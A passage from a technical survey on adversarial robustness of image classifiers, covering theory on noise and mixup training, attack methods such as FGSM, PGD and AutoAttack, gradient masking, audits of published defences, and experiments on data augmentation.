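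A network trained to resist attack can still do worse in noise. Ford and colleagues found that the MNIST network Mądry and colleagues had trained against attack was less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise, at 78.2% against 96.9%. It had apparently learnt to treat each pixel as simply black or white, which stops small changes from having an effect but gives a decision boundary that is far from flat. Evidence about one kind of corruption also does not carry over to all the others. On CIFAR-10, training on noise and adversarial training both reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained on mild noise 19.4%.

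### Why ordinary training methods might help

If errors in noise and errors under attack are connected, training on noise should provide some protection. Christopher Bishop gave a reason in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). For small noise, it has nearly the same effect as a penalty on the network's gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes with each input value. With a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Add Gaussian noise ξ to the input, approximate f(x + ξ) by its first two derivatives, and average over the noise:

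$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss and the second is a gradient penalty. The third depends on the function's curvature and averages to zero if the network's output at each input equals the average correct answer there. The remaining gradient penalty is close to the one Ross and Doshi-Velez added to resist attacks, although theirs applies to the gradient of the loss. For a linear model, the gradient is just w, so the third term is zero and training on noise is exactly equivalent to weight decay with a penalty of σ²‖w‖₂².

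The argument assumes that the noise is small, the network is smooth and the fit is already good. The first assumption is the most problematic. If the network fits an image exactly, an attack of ℓ2 length r can raise the squared error to about r²‖∇f(x)‖², while noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value adds σ²‖∇f(x)‖² on average. The two penalties are equal only when σ equals r. Matching an attack of length 0.5 therefore takes noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such noise would obscure most of the picture, and the small-noise approximation would no longer apply. Bishop's equivalence is a good reason to expect training with mild noise to give some protection, but only against very small attacks.

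Mixup, another kind of augmentation, also has theoretical support. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% stop sign and 30% speed limit sign gets a label that is 70% "stop". *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) adapts an approximation method that others had used to analyse dropout. It shows that training on these blends is roughly the same as ordinary training with extra terms in the loss that depend on the network's first and second derivatives.

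They then proved that an approximation of the mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under attack. Pushing the mixup loss down should therefore push down the loss under attack too. The result covers ℓ2 attacks up to ε_mix√d, and so also ℓ∞ attacks up to ε_mix, where

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}=R\cdot c_x\cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda],\qquad R=\min_i\,\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\,x_i)\big|.$$

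The factor E[1 − λ] is the average share of the second image in a blend, after a reweighting that makes the first image the main one. The constant c_x is a lower limit on the typical size of the values in a training image. R measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image, for the training image where they line up least closely.

The proof applies to two-class models that use the logistic loss and classify all their training images correctly. It covers linear models and ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The networks must have no constant terms, so that their output is the product of the gradient and the input.

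The size of the protected region depends on R, which may be tiny. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 100 artificial data points with ten values each, R rose from 0.00002 to 0.061. If an image classifier also reached 0.061, with c_x = 0.5 and blending proportions drawn evenly between 0 and 1, ε_mix would be about 0.01, a third of the budget of 8/255. R could easily be smaller for images with thousands of input values, because two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

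An upper bound also helps only if it is low. Blended labels are uncertain, so the mixup loss stays above zero even for a model that fits the blends perfectly, and the bound therefore still allows errors under attack. Zhang and colleagues claim robustness only against small attacks, which tend to take a single step. They leave larger attacks with many steps to future work that would combine mixup with adversarial training.

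A more recent theory, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025), covers augmentation in general. It starts from the idea that a small change to an image can have the same effect on a network's output as a small change to the network's weights. If augmentation keeps the loss low all around each image, the loss should also stay low when the weights change slightly, a condition known as a flat minimum. From this, Yoo and Yoon derive a tighter bound on the error under changes in the data, which they take to include attacks.

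Their main assumption is that the augmentation has some chance of producing every change within a certain radius of the image. Gaussian noise formally satisfies this for every radius. But with σ = 0.1 and 3,072 values, nearly all noisy copies land about 5.5 away from the image, and practically none land within 0.5, where an attacker would look. The theory also concerns models with zero expected loss on the augmented data. Such models would classify noisy test images almost perfectly, whereas Ford and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.5%.

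The bound also includes a term for how much the new data differ from the old. For adversarial images this term can be as large as 1, which can make the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theory is more useful for choosing which augmentations to try. Yoo and Yoon measured how close augmented images stay to the originals on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. AugMix, which blends images, produced many close copies, while two methods that use another network to restyle images produced almost none. Yoo and Yoon report that augmentations with many close copies improved robustness more consistently.

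### Why they might not be enough

All of these arguments assume that ordinary training would find a robust classifier if it were slightly smoother or had better coverage. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which this is false. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many other features is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean has the same sign as the class but is close to zero.

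Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the class. One of them alone is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction, their average centres on −0.03 times the class, and a classifier that relies on it is right less than 1% of the time. The single strong feature takes the values +1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign.

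Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict on such data. If its clean accuracy is at least 99%, its robust accuracy is at most 19%. If its clean accuracy is 96%, the limit rises to 76%. Even unlimited training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution the data are drawn from. Tsipras and colleagues also analyze a linear classifier whose weights have a fixed total size. Even with this limit on the weights, ordinary training gives it clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

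Real pictures may differ from the theoretical case. People recognise road signs accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, so an accurate and robust classifier for signs presumably exists. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such a classifier may exist for a given task, but point out that ordinary training could still rely on fragile features if they are available. On MNIST, they obtained a robust linear classifier without adversarial training by giving it only the pixels that were fairly well correlated with the label, though its clean accuracy was somewhat lower. An ordinary method can therefore work if it happens to remove the fragile features, but the usual aims of augmentation and regularisation do not ensure that it will.

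Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that non-robust features are widespread in standard image datasets. These are patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy or reverse. In one experiment, they altered images so that a classifier assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then trained a new classifier on those images using the wrong classes as labels. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts, classifiers trained on non-robust features alone still did well on ordinary images. Ordinary training on a dataset that contained only robust features produced classifiers with good robustness.

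The second result is encouraging for training-time methods because it shows that the right data can protect a model without adversarial training. But this requires separating the robust features from the others, which adding rain or rotation to the pictures does not do. The first result is a problem for ensembles because models trained on the same pictures will probably learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack on one may fool the rest.

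Other researchers have disputed parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, and proposes testing whether a network can learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern that looks meaningless to people may still be part of something they would recognise. It could then be hard to train a network to discard the fragile features without damaging the robust ones.

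The most recent reply, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), argues that some adversarial examples do not directly use non-robust features. It calls them adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A second model trained separately may not share such a blind spot, so a vote between models in an ensemble could correct the error. But if the attack uses a feature in the data, the second model has probably learnt that feature too. How much an ensemble helps would then depend on the proportion of each kind of example, and on whether the attacker knows about the ensemble and searches for a change that fools every member.

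Robust classifiers may also need more training data, a point Tsipras and colleagues credit to Schmidt and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). An invented case shows how this can happen. Each example has 10,000 features, and each feature equals the class (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner reverses the signs of the training examples in class −1, then uses the average of all the training examples as its weights.

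With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but on a new example the errors cancel and the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 makes the same errors add up, and the learner is nearly always wrong. With 25 training examples, the weights are accurate enough that the learner is nearly always right even under this attack. A test on unaltered data would therefore not have revealed that one example was far too few for robust accuracy. This result covers only one learning rule on artificial data, but it suggests that augmentation might not be enough for robust accuracy even when it improves clean accuracy, since altered copies of one road sign probably carry less new information than pictures of other road signs.

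Even when a robust network exists and fits the training data, training may not find it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that, once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, further training leads it towards a solution of this problem, or at least a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for one:

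$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example}$$

Training favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the data in the ℓ2 norm. Vardi and colleagues show that for a neural network, it can instead put the boundary close to the data.

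Their simplest example has d data points at right angles to one another, each at distance √d from the origin. In a robust network, each point has its own hidden unit, and the constant terms keep the other units switched off. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation of at least √d/2, which is about 28 when d = 3,072. A second network has smaller weights and no constant terms, so training is biased toward it. But at every data point, all the other units are exactly at the threshold of switching on, and a perturbation of length 2.8 activates enough of them to change the answer.

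Under the conditions of the general theorem, every network that training can converge to has this weakness, and the same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on every training example and every such network. This matches what researchers see in practice, where single perturbations can fool a network on many images and attacks can transfer between networks. The theory also complicates the case for weight decay, because in the example an explicit penalty on the weights would favour the fragile network even more strongly.

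The theorem's conditions are far from those of a road-sign classifier. The data points, or at least those with the lowest scores, must be nearly at right angles to one another and few compared with the number of input dimensions. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues used artificial points with random labels and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The perturbation still worked when there were far more points than the theorem allows, and the width of the network made almost no difference. Vardi and colleagues did not study augmentation, dropout or early stopping. Early stopping would halt training well before the network reached the limit that the theorem describes.

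There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that simpler models are safer. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied linear and quadratic classifiers and attributed their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations to too little flexibility for the difficulty of the task. The summary table in the survey by Ashmore and colleagues marks simpler models as supporting robustness, but this may hold only for noise in the training data and not for attacks.

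### Using theory to judge a particular network

Theory makes the weak claim plausible, since mild noise and mixup should help a little against small attacks. It gives much less support to the strong claim, because the methods that should help do so only against small perturbations, and ordinary training can favor fragile solutions for several reasons. Theory doesn't even settle whether weight decay helps or hurts. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its margin unchanged, Bishop's equivalence links a weight penalty to smoother outputs, and the example of Vardi and colleagues links small weights to fragility.

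None of these results gives the robust accuracy of a particular network. The formulas require the curvature of its boundary, the direction of its gradient at every image or a list of the features it uses, and developers rarely know any of these. They also cannot simply calculate how far each image is from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

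In theory, any protection from noise or mixup should shrink quickly as the budget grows, so a result at one small budget is weak evidence about larger ones. Single-step attacks are also a poor test of mixup, because they are the kind it has the best theoretical chance of resisting. An experiment that used nothing stronger could easily make a small gain look like a large one.

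## How robustness is measured and how tests overstate it

Robust accuracy depends on the most damaging change to each image within the budget, which nobody can compute exactly for most neural networks. Testers instead run an attack, which is a search for a damaging change. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed a damaging change.

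Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier still labels 35 out of 100 images correctly under one attack. A better attack might break 30 of those 35, and measured robust accuracy would drop to 5% without any change to the classifier. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) contrast attacks with proofs of robustness, which give a lower bound but are much harder to carry out.

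A claim of incidental robustness is weaker still because it usually rests on comparing two upper bounds. If dropout raises measured robust accuracy from 8% to 12%, it may have moved some images farther from the decision boundary. Or it may have made the search harder without moving the boundary, in which case a stronger attack could bring both figures to zero. Almost any training method can look protective under a weak attack, because almost anything that changes how the loss varies around an image can cause more searches to fail.

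### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of the common attacks. It makes one change to the image:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The method uses only the signs of the gradient and shifts each input value by the full ℓ∞ budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier and matches the worst-case signs in the earlier calculation. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it farther on.

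Carlini and Wagner tried to make classifiers assign images to a randomly chosen wrong class, letting the attack change each image as much as it needed. FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded on 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. A version that took many small steps succeeded on 100% and 99%. FGSM was designed to be fast, and a tester who uses nothing else learns little about how small a change can cause an error.

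Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack inside adversarial training, is the standard one with many steps. It starts from a random point x₀ within the budget and repeats

$$x_{k+1}=P\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size. P trims each pixel value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Take a pixel value of 0.50, a budget of 8/255 and steps of 0.01, and for simplicity start at the original image. Three upward steps bring the value to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so P cuts it back to 0.531. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value turns around. With an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and P shortens the total change if it is longer than ε.

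Several settings determine how strong PGD is. With too few steps, the search stops before it has raised the loss much. With only one random start, it can get stuck where no small step raises the loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues remark in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that repeating an attack can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. Croce and Hein found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running many more may not help. The choice of loss can matter more than all the other settings.

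Some results for ordinary augmentation show how much of an apparent gain in robustness can depend on the attack. *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version with FGSM and ten-step PGD. CutMix, one of the training methods, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels.

| Training | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD |
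|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.60% | 0.43% |
| Mixup | 21.43% | 6.22% |
| CutMix | 23.43% | 4.89% |

Under FGSM, the two methods seem to gain 17 and 19 percentage points. Under PGD, they gain about 6 and 4, so the first now gains more. This is roughly what the theory of mixup predicts. Ten steps of PGD is still not many, so even the smaller gains may be too high.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would work without anyone tuning it for each new model. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image:

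- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped improving on its best result, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class.
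- Another run uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also towards nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the classifier's scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

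An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Measured this way, accuracy is lower than under any single attack when the attacks succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 model kept 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% accuracy under the four attacks individually, but only 29.35% under all four together.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, whose result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 models, and larger than 30 for eight. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The overestimate varied so much between defences that subtracting a typical amount would not correct the published figures.

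They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. That caution seems justified. AutoAttack left 18.50% robust accuracy on a network with an unusual activation function called k-winners-take-all, while Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that reduced robust accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained network with the same function. The two networks may not have been identical, but the gap is large.

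### How a gradient can disappear

Gradient masking is a state in which attacks that follow the gradient fail although adversarial examples still exist nearby. A change of scale is enough to produce it. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a stop sign the scores 5 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit". The probability of the wrong class depends on the gap between the scores, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability:

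$$p_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_{\text{right}}-z_{\text{wrong}}}}\qquad\qquad \nabla_x L=p_{\text{wrong}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla_x z_{\text{right}}\big)$$

With a gap of 2 between the scores, the probability of the wrong class is 0.12 and the attack has a gradient to follow. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no decisions, because the larger score stays larger for every image, and so no image moves closer to the boundary or farther from it. But the gap is now 200, and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number the usual 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the tester would record the image as robust.

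An attacker can undo this by dividing the scores by 100. A better remedy for a tester is a loss that does not depend on the scale at all, which is the purpose of the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{best wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}}{z_{\text{highest}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third-highest. If a third class in the example had a score of 1, the loss would be −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would give −200/400, which is the same.

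Croce and Hein showed the effect on a real CIFAR-10 model. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and their cross-entropy attack left it with 79.67% accuracy. The targeted version of the new loss reduced this to 41.16%. Another model kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted loss. Both attacks used the same search procedure, so a tester who used only cross-entropy, the more common loss, would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both models.

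Ordinary training can change the scale of the scores too. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its loss further by making all its scores larger, whereas weight decay limits this growth. A cross-entropy attack could therefore make the network without weight decay look more robust even if the margins were the same. Label smoothing, which trains on slightly uncertain labels, also affects the scores, so its robustness results need the same scrutiny. Masking can unintentionally bias a comparison between ordinary methods in either direction.

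### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking came from distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the probabilities that a larger one produces, so that the small network can run on cheaper hardware. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to resist attack by using two networks of the same size. When training the first network, they divided its scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. They then trained the second network at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels, and set T back to 1 for use on new images.

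The defense appeared to work well, cutting the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to a smoother model, whose gradients were smaller by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

That factor came from the size of the network's scores. A network trained with its scores divided by a temperature T of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when T is set back to 1. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed an existing attack to shrink the scores again and made two other small changes to it. The modified attack reached the class they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In their longer paper, they measured the average total size of the scores as 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482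 in one distilled at T = 100, where the gradient rounded to zero in most cases.

Their own attacks, which used a more stable loss, then succeeded on every image they tried. That success rate alone proves little, because they counted a success however large the change to the image was. But the changes were about as small as for ordinary networks, approximately equal in the ℓ∞ norm and only slightly larger in the ℓ2 norm, so distillation had barely increased the change needed to cause an error. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after they had rescaled the scores, and they could not explain why.

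### Two audits of published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined how common such problems were in nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. The defences' developers claimed resistance to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Some of these seven contained a step with no usable gradient, some behaved randomly, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

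If one step has no gradient, the attacker runs the network as it is but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. If the network is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. All the results below are for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and PixelDefend replaces the image with a more probable one nearby.

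| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is worse than it looks, because a network adversarially trained without the encoding still classified about half the images correctly. The developers had trained against an attack that was too weak for the encoding, so the network never learnt to resist a stronger one. Both defences that survived the audit used adversarial training.

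One of the broken defences resembles dropout. It switches off some neurons at random each time the network classifies an image, and its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy to 0%. A single-step test can therefore overstate the robustness of a random network. The result does not rule out a benefit from ordinary dropout, which developers normally switch off after training.

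By 2020 nearly all developers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and broke every one. Most gave no more protection than an undefended baseline. The developers' usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what attack the new one required.

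Tramèr and colleagues had to adapt their attack to evaluate k-winners-take-all, a defense in which each layer of the network keeps its largest values (here, a tenth of them) and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point doesn't predict the gradient at the next. The defense's developers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts and claimed 13.1% robust accuracy, or 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but it found adversarial examples more or less by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the abrupt changes and reduced robust accuracy to 0%, or 0.16% with adversarial training.

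The audits covered methods whose developers had made strong claims, and nobody has made such claims for most assurance methods, so 13 failures out of 13 do not show that dropout and augmentation must fail as well. An attack that cuts a method's accuracy under attack from 50% to zero refutes the claim that the method solved much of the problem, but it does not show whether some other method achieves a real 4%. Tramèr and colleagues state that they do not wish to claim the techniques have no merit, only that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

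Many of the broken defences added a random or non-differentiable step to the finished classifier, while augmentation and weight decay leave an ordinary network with ordinary gradients. This removes some causes of gradient masking, but not all. Defensive distillation also left an ordinary network, and its scores were still large enough to hide the gradient. The audits are mainly useful here as a warning about measurement. Experts who were trying to test their own defences properly overestimated robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, and a researcher who reports robust accuracy as a side result of work on augmentation has less reason to test it thoroughly.

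### Baselines and certificates

Readers also need a range of results to judge a gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, the low end is the 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured for thermometer encoding without adversarial training. They saw no measurable improvement over standard models. At the high end, the best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, which combined adversarial training with additional data, had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

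Those figures are six years old, and a safety argument written today should not use them as the state of the art. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, supplies newer ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defence models by then and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. The second figure is useful because a specially designed attack may have reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did. Anyone who cites an entry should give the date, the norm and the budget, since later attacks can lower the model's accuracy figure and newer models can surpass it.

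A formal certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a given image. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Attacks give an upper bound, because they can miss changes that would work, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much remains unknown. For one MNIST model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein give a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, so no future attack within that budget can reduce its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points. Such a narrow gap is unusual, and the model's developers had trained it to make the proof possible. Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, could not yet compete with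 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A classifier trained with ordinary augmentation and dropout will usually have only an attack-based figure.

### Checking a claim of incidental robustness

A reader who meets a claim that some training method also protects against attack can check most of the following from the published results:

- The claim gives the norm, the budget and the attacker's access to the model.
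- The researchers trained the same network with and without the method, more than once, and attacked all versions in the same way. They also attacked an adversarially trained network for scale.
- The attack took many steps from several random starts, and adding more of either no longer lowered the accuracy.
- At least one attack used a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, and at least one used no gradients. AutoAttack meets both conditions.
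- Attacks with many steps did at least as well as single-step attacks, and white-box attacks did at least as well as black-box ones.
- Accuracy fell as the budget grew, and reached zero when the attacker could change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, found no errors on images where the gradient attack had failed.
- Someone tried to design an attack against this particular method.

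Athalye and colleagues list the comparisons between attacks, the larger budgets and the random sampling as ways to spot masked gradients. A reader can apply these checks to a table of results in a few minutes. Wang and colleagues, for example, report that their adversarially trained network kept 48.95% accuracy under FGSM but 68.00% under ten steps of PGD. They consider the higher figure natural because the network had trained on the same PGD attack. But a working ten-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step attack, so if the budgets were equal, the true robust accuracy is at most 48.95% and the PGD figure is useless as a baseline.

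Their CIFAR-100 results have the same problem. Mixup appears to raise robust accuracy under PGD by 9 points, from 5.98% to 15.15%. Under FGSM, a cruder attack, the figures are only 2.81% and 7.53%, so PGD missed errors in both networks. Some gain may remain, but it is probably smaller than 9 points. AutoAttack, which they did not run, would have been a better test.

Passing these checks does not prove that a robustness gain is real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs of gradient masking as a sufficient test, although those signs miss some cases. A failed check is good evidence that a robustness figure is wrong, while a pass rules out only some of the possible errors. Even an accurate figure applies only to changes within the budget used in the test. Meyers (2025),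 in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of adversarial performance in the real world.

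## Experiments on data augmentation and noise

Developers augment training images mostly to prepare a model for new positions, different light and imperfect cameras. Several kinds of augmentation also gained a reputation for protecting against attacks, often from experiments that combined them with other augmentation or used weak attacks. When researchers later tested them one at a time, most raised robust accuracy by a few percentage points or not at all, and some made classifiers easier to attack.

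The main practices change an image in these ways:

- Flips, crops and small rotations change where the object is and how it is oriented. A mirrored lorry is still a lorry, but a mirrored "turn left" sign means something else, so developers of a road-sign classifier have to leave some flips out.
- Colour changes alter brightness, contrast or saturation to imitate different lighting.
- Random erasing and its close relative Cutout blank out part of the picture, so that the model cannot rely on any single part.
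- Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, much as a poor sensor would.
- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. CutMix, which *AugRmixAT* (2022) describes as combining the ideas of mixup and Cutout, pastes a patch of one picture into another and divides the label in proportion.
- AugMix alters one picture in several ordinary ways and blends the results. Its purpose is to improve accuracy on new images and under corruption such as fog.

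### Each practice on its own

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether effects attributed to new methods in earlier studies were due to old ones. All the studies they reviewed had tested mixup, CutMix and similar methods on top of flips, rotations and colour changes. They therefore trained ResNet-18, a small member of a common family of image networks, with each method alone and in combination, and varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%. An earlier paper from the same group, *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), describes a similar test of mixup on the larger ResNet-50.

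Three other studies used different networks. Wang and colleagues compared ten existing kinds of augmentation on Wide ResNet-34-10 in *The Power of Many*. Yoo and Yoon tested their theory of augmentation on Wide ResNet-40-2. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by rotating and shifting images in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The table gives the studies' main results for networks without adversarial training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes of position and colour.

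| Practice | Images and network | Attack and budget | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, rotations and colour changes | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD, ℓ2 0.1 and ℓ∞ 1/255 | Much higher |
| Cutout | As above | As above | Slightly lower |
| Mixup | As above | As above | Much lower |
| CutMix | As above | As above | Much lower |
| Mixup | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | PGD, 100 steps, ℓ2 0.25 and 0.5 | Much lower |
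| RandAugment | CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Wide ResNet-34-10 | Weak: lowest of four attacks, budget not given | CIFAR-10: 0.43% → 3.46%; SVHN: 9.78% → 10.87% |
| Random erasing | As above | As above | CIFAR-10: 0.43% → 0.80%; SVHN: 9.78% → 15.46% |
| Mixup | As above | As above | CIFAR-10: 0.43% → 6.22%; SVHN: 9.78% → 1.36% |
| CutMix | As above | As above | CIFAR-10: 0.43% → 4.89%; SVHN: 9.78% → 5.35% |
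| AugMix | As above | As above | CIFAR-10: 0.43% → 3.32%; SVHN: 9.78% → 17.19% |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-40-2 | Weak: PGD, 20 steps, ℓ2 0.5 | 22.33% → 29.32% |
| AugMix | As above | Weak: PGD, 7 steps, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.52% → 0.43% |
| Random rotations and shifts | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Grid search, up to 30° and 10% of the image size | 31% → 34% |

The first five rows give only the direction of each effect because the researchers published those results as plots. For Wide ResNet-34-10, each figure is the lowest that Wang and colleagues report across four attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a random start, ten-step PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. None of the studies used AutoAttack.

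Because the attack was weak, the gains in the table are less reliable than the failures. Seven steps of PGD were enough to make the AugMix network misclassify 99.57% of images, and a stronger attack could not change that conclusion. The 6.22% for mixup and the 29.32% for AugMix are less certain because better attacks might reduce them.

### Flips, crops and colour changes

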